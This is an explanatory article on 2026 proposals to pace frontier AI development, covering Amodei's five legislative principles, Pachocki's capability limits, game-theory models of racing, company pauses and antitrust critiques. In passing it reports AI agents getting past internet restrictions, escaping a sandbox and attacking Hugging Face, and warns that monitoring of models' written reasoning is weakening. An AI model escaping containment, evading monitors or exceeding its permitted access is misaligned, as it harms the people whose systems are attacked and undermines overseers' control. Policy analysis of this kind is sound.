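The agreement among companies needs government help because competitors who jointly slow their work may break antitrust law. Amodei asked for a waiver, according to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026). He also suggested four levels of agreement with China, ranging from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* One level is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei models on SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles.

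The newspaper objects that satellites can count missiles but cannot measure how fast AI is improving inside a data centre. It notes that the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not reliably detect them. Checking a speed limit on AI would require people inside the data centre, which makes the embedded evaluators more important than the rest of the plan. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

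Other company leaders endorsed the idea without accepting all of its terms. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would not restrict internal use, which led to the break-ins of June and July.

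### Five principles for a law

After the Democrats won Congress, Amodei turned to legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, he rejected a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei does not explain why he believes this or say whether he would still oppose a pause that included everyone.

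Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out the five principles, which would apply to companies at or near the frontier:

1. Companies assess the risks when they start training a new frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. They publish serious incidents.
2. A government body, or a third party it has approved, tests and audits the models. The authorities can block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
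3. Companies give embedded evaluators access similar to that of employees.
4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The regulator can extend the wait.
5. The authorities can stop a company from training or deploying a model if its safety and security do not match its capabilities.

The rules on internal use would close the gap that the Medicare case exposed. Amodei wants the federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* also proposes a national framework built on what the states have tried.

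Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows a nuclear reaction. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that he wants people to use the time for longer safety tests and better protections. If each generation of models has to wait 60 to 90 days before it helps build the next, there can be at most four to six generations a year. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait, which would allow 26. The trial is useful for learning how such a rule works, but the limit is very loose. A wait of any length also doesn't limit how much each generation improves on the last. Regulators would have to define "much more capable" carefully, or a company could divide one big improvement into several small ones.

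### Pachocki's common limits

Pachocki would limit how capable models become until safety research catches up. He wrote in September that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate*. He promised that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *An Alien Mind*), but thought broader measures were also necessary. The Tribune's *‘No one ready for consequences of AI's rapid rise’* reports that he also wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority.

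On 22 November he made a more specific proposal that developers agree on a limit and promise not to cross it until they had reached a "concrete milestone" in understanding and monitoring AI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* noted that he did not say what the limit should be or when it should start.

One example of a milestone in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) is an alternative to systems that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Pachocki warns that such monitoring is becoming less effective.

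The limit would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A perplexity of 2 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI measures perplexity on a fixed sample of its own code and publishes the logarithm, which was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the perplexities are about 2.7 and 2.5. Pachocki thinks new abilities may appear when the logarithm reaches 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2, but he doesn't know which abilities, and he has not proposed that range as the limit.

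This would be hard to turn into a rule. Companies test on different data, so their figures are not comparable. Later training can also make a model more capable without changing the perplexity measured earlier, and a company close to the limit would have reason to choose a test on which its model did badly. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier at all, though he still prefers pacing to a pause. Pachocki proposes combining several measures and agreeing on common tests.

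Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, adopted the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They want limits on how far AI can surpass people, and would raise those limits as safeguards improve. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that they want limits because even a perfectly aligned system could slip out of human control. Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

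| Proposal | What a company does alone | What depends on rivals | What needs governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Nothing promised | Using the tools once they exist | American support for an international effort to develop them |
| Amodei | Anthropic admits evaluators, delays its next model and tries a 14-day wait | Common standards and limits on pace | An antitrust waiver, legislation and an agreement with China |
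| Pachocki and OpenAI | OpenAI publishes its perplexity results and holds back scaling when it sees a need | A common limit, with milestones for passing it | International coordination |

### Why a promise that suits both companies can fail

OpenAI complained in November that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. The following example shows why that matters. Two companies, A and B, each decide whether to restrain their development or race. The invented numbers show how much each outcome is worth to each company.

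| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| A races | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Joint restraint is the best outcome for both companies. If A is sure that B will show restraint, A should too, because it gets 4 instead of the 3 it would get by racing. If A is sure that B will race, A should race too, because it gets 2 instead of the 0 it would get by showing restraint.

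Now suppose A thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that B will show restraint. Restraint is worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 to A on average, while racing is worth 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.6, so A races. B reasons the same way, and each gets 2 instead of the 4 it would have got if both had shown restraint. They race because each is less than two thirds confident that the other will show restraint, even though neither is greedy or dishonest.

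Verification lowers the confidence each company needs in the other before it restrains itself. Suppose that, half the time, evaluators catch a company racing in secret early enough for its rival to start racing too. Both companies are then in a joint race, which is worth 2 to each. On average, a company that restrains itself now gets 1 instead of 0 if its rival races, and a company that races gets 2.5 instead of 3 if its rival restrains itself. A now needs only 40 per cent confidence in B, so it restrains itself when its confidence is 60 per cent.

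Companies may be in a harder position than this. If racing alone is worth 5, A does better by racing, whatever B does, so trusting B would not change A's best choice. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Verification can still help by reducing the expected gain from cheating.

| Chance of catching secret racing in time | Confidence A needs if racing alone is worth 3 | Confidence A needs if racing alone is worth 5 |
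|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | No confidence is enough |
| 50% | 40% | 67% |
| 90% | 10% | 11% |

Several studies use harsher assumptions than the first example. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats competition between countries as a prisoner's dilemma, assuming that each cares more about its position relative to its rival than about safety. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game between two companies in which unsafe development always has a higher payoff in the current round (2.4 instead of 1.0 against a careful rival, and 2.0 instead of 0.6 against a careless one) but brings a growing risk of setbacks later. Companies in that position would agree to restraint only if they looked well beyond the next round.

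How quickly evaluators find a breach matters as much as whether they find it. Amodei writes that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to his essay. An evaluator who found a breach after three months might be too late to help the company that had kept its word. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, discusses a way to shorten the delay, in which a single auditor would test several developers' models and all the developers would pause if any model failed.

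The same problem arises between governments. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states, one ahead of the other, that each choose between racing and pausing. The New Indian Express explains that in one outcome the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up. The newspaper interprets Amodei's September essay as an attempt to prevent this by denying China chips. In the model, however, the laggard stops racing once it fears a catastrophe more. Sharing evidence of accidents with Beijing might therefore do more than export controls, but Amodei gave that idea only one sentence.

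### What the companies paused

Companies restrained themselves to a limited extent in 2026. In August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on models meant for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). After another agent got past its internet restrictions in September, OpenAI announced a wider pause in training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. It said in November that the September pause had a "real competitive cost".

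Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In November it moved the start of its next model's main training to January 2027. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic will wait longer if its safeguards are not ready, and that small-scale research continues. It also reports that more than 100 technical staff are due to join the dozens who have already moved to safety and related work.

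Anthropic and Google both continued to release frontier models. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian report, notes that Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

These pauses show that a company will sometimes accept a loss without a promise from its rivals. But they are weak evidence that any company would stay behind for a year, because most lasted only weeks, and a company whose agents break into other people's computers has its own reasons to stop and repair its systems. Governments can also impose a delay, and the US can already do so through export controls. Fortune reported that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with them.

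### Companies that oppose a common slowdown

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he pointed to Meta's decision to hold back a model. On this view, a company should fix a product it has doubts about, and its competitors need not wait. This works for faults a company finds and takes seriously, but not for those it misses because it hasn't looked, which may harm other people.

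Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, has criticized Amodei for longer. In June 2025 he said that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, and that safe development should happen in the open and not "in a dark room". He also accused Amodei of thinking that only Anthropic should build AI, which Anthropic denied. Huang said this before the incidents of 2026, and has since signed the White House accord, which sets no limit on the pace of development. Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest, because it sells chips to most of the companies that would slow down.

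Advocates of open models, who share Huang's preference for openness, have a particular reason to worry about pacing. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can use the model to help build a better one the same day. A legal waiting period would either fail to prevent this or require the developer to delay publication. Willison notes that Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models and instead wants a crackdown on large-scale distillation. That does not resolve the advocates' concern, because a rule can restrict open models without banning them.

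Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) questions whether the world needs a global agreement on the pace of AI development to stop an agent from escaping a badly configured sandbox. It argues for narrower remedies, including certified containment, quick incident reports and full liability for negligence. These measures would probably have prevented or shortened most of the known incidents of 2026. Amodei's case for going further depends on what more capable systems will do.

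### How soon AI could do the research

In September 2026 more than 20 researchers published a paper on this question. They include Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI. Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (2026) reports that some extrapolations, which the researchers call tentative, suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

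This extrapolation could fail if computing power grows more slowly or if long projects need abilities that shorter tasks do not test. The paper still matters for a possible international agreement because senior people from rival companies put their names to it. But several of them run the companies whose progress it describes, so their endorsement is not independent confirmation.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award in computing with Hinton and Bengio, disagrees with them about what current AI systems will lead to. He calls large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, disputed in September that OpenAI's newest model was artificial general intelligence,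 according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026).

If LeCun and Marcus are right to doubt the companies' forecasts, a treaty against superintelligence is premature. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were language models without human-level general intelligence. LeCun's argument is therefore stronger against limits on capability than against incident reports or outside testing. People who doubt the forecasts can still support rules for AI companies, as Marcus did when he told the US Senate in 2023 that AI needed independent oversight.

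### Do the rules protect large companies?

Il Foglio observes that economists normally suspect a cartel when the heads of rival firms agree on how fast their products should improve. President Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express answers by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit.

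The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* predicts that the burdens will crush new companies while established ones can bear them. It also questions the evaluators' independence. It reports that METR gets some of its money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister, and that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as another evaluator for $1 billion over five years. An evaluator with a contract that large might hesitate to publish bad news about its client. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complains in Freedom Bunker that Amodei talks a lot about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it.

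Amodei replies that the rules would exempt smaller companies. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the thresholds Anthropic proposed in June would limit the rules to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and $100 million in research spending would be exempt, however large its model. But Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute the claim that revenue exemptions spare them extra compliance work.

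The charge fits some of the proposals better than others. Embedded evaluators cost Anthropic money and reduce its confidentiality, which is why Il Foglio considers that commitment credible. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for negligence even if they have followed every rule, whereas a company trying to protect itself would more likely ask for immunity. Pachocki's limit could hurt the leading company most, because it would have to stop at the limit while others caught up. An agreement that slowed everyone's progress equally would suit the leaders much better, since they would keep their lead.

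The antitrust waiver gives the strongest grounds for suspicion. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the American law firm Holland & Knight, warns that courts could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement among competitors to restrict output. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection, so the companies may need a new law. Rivals who met to discuss safety could also exchange product plans or agree on release dates. Congress could reduce that danger by limiting the waiver to listed safety measures, requiring an official at every meeting and setting an expiry date.
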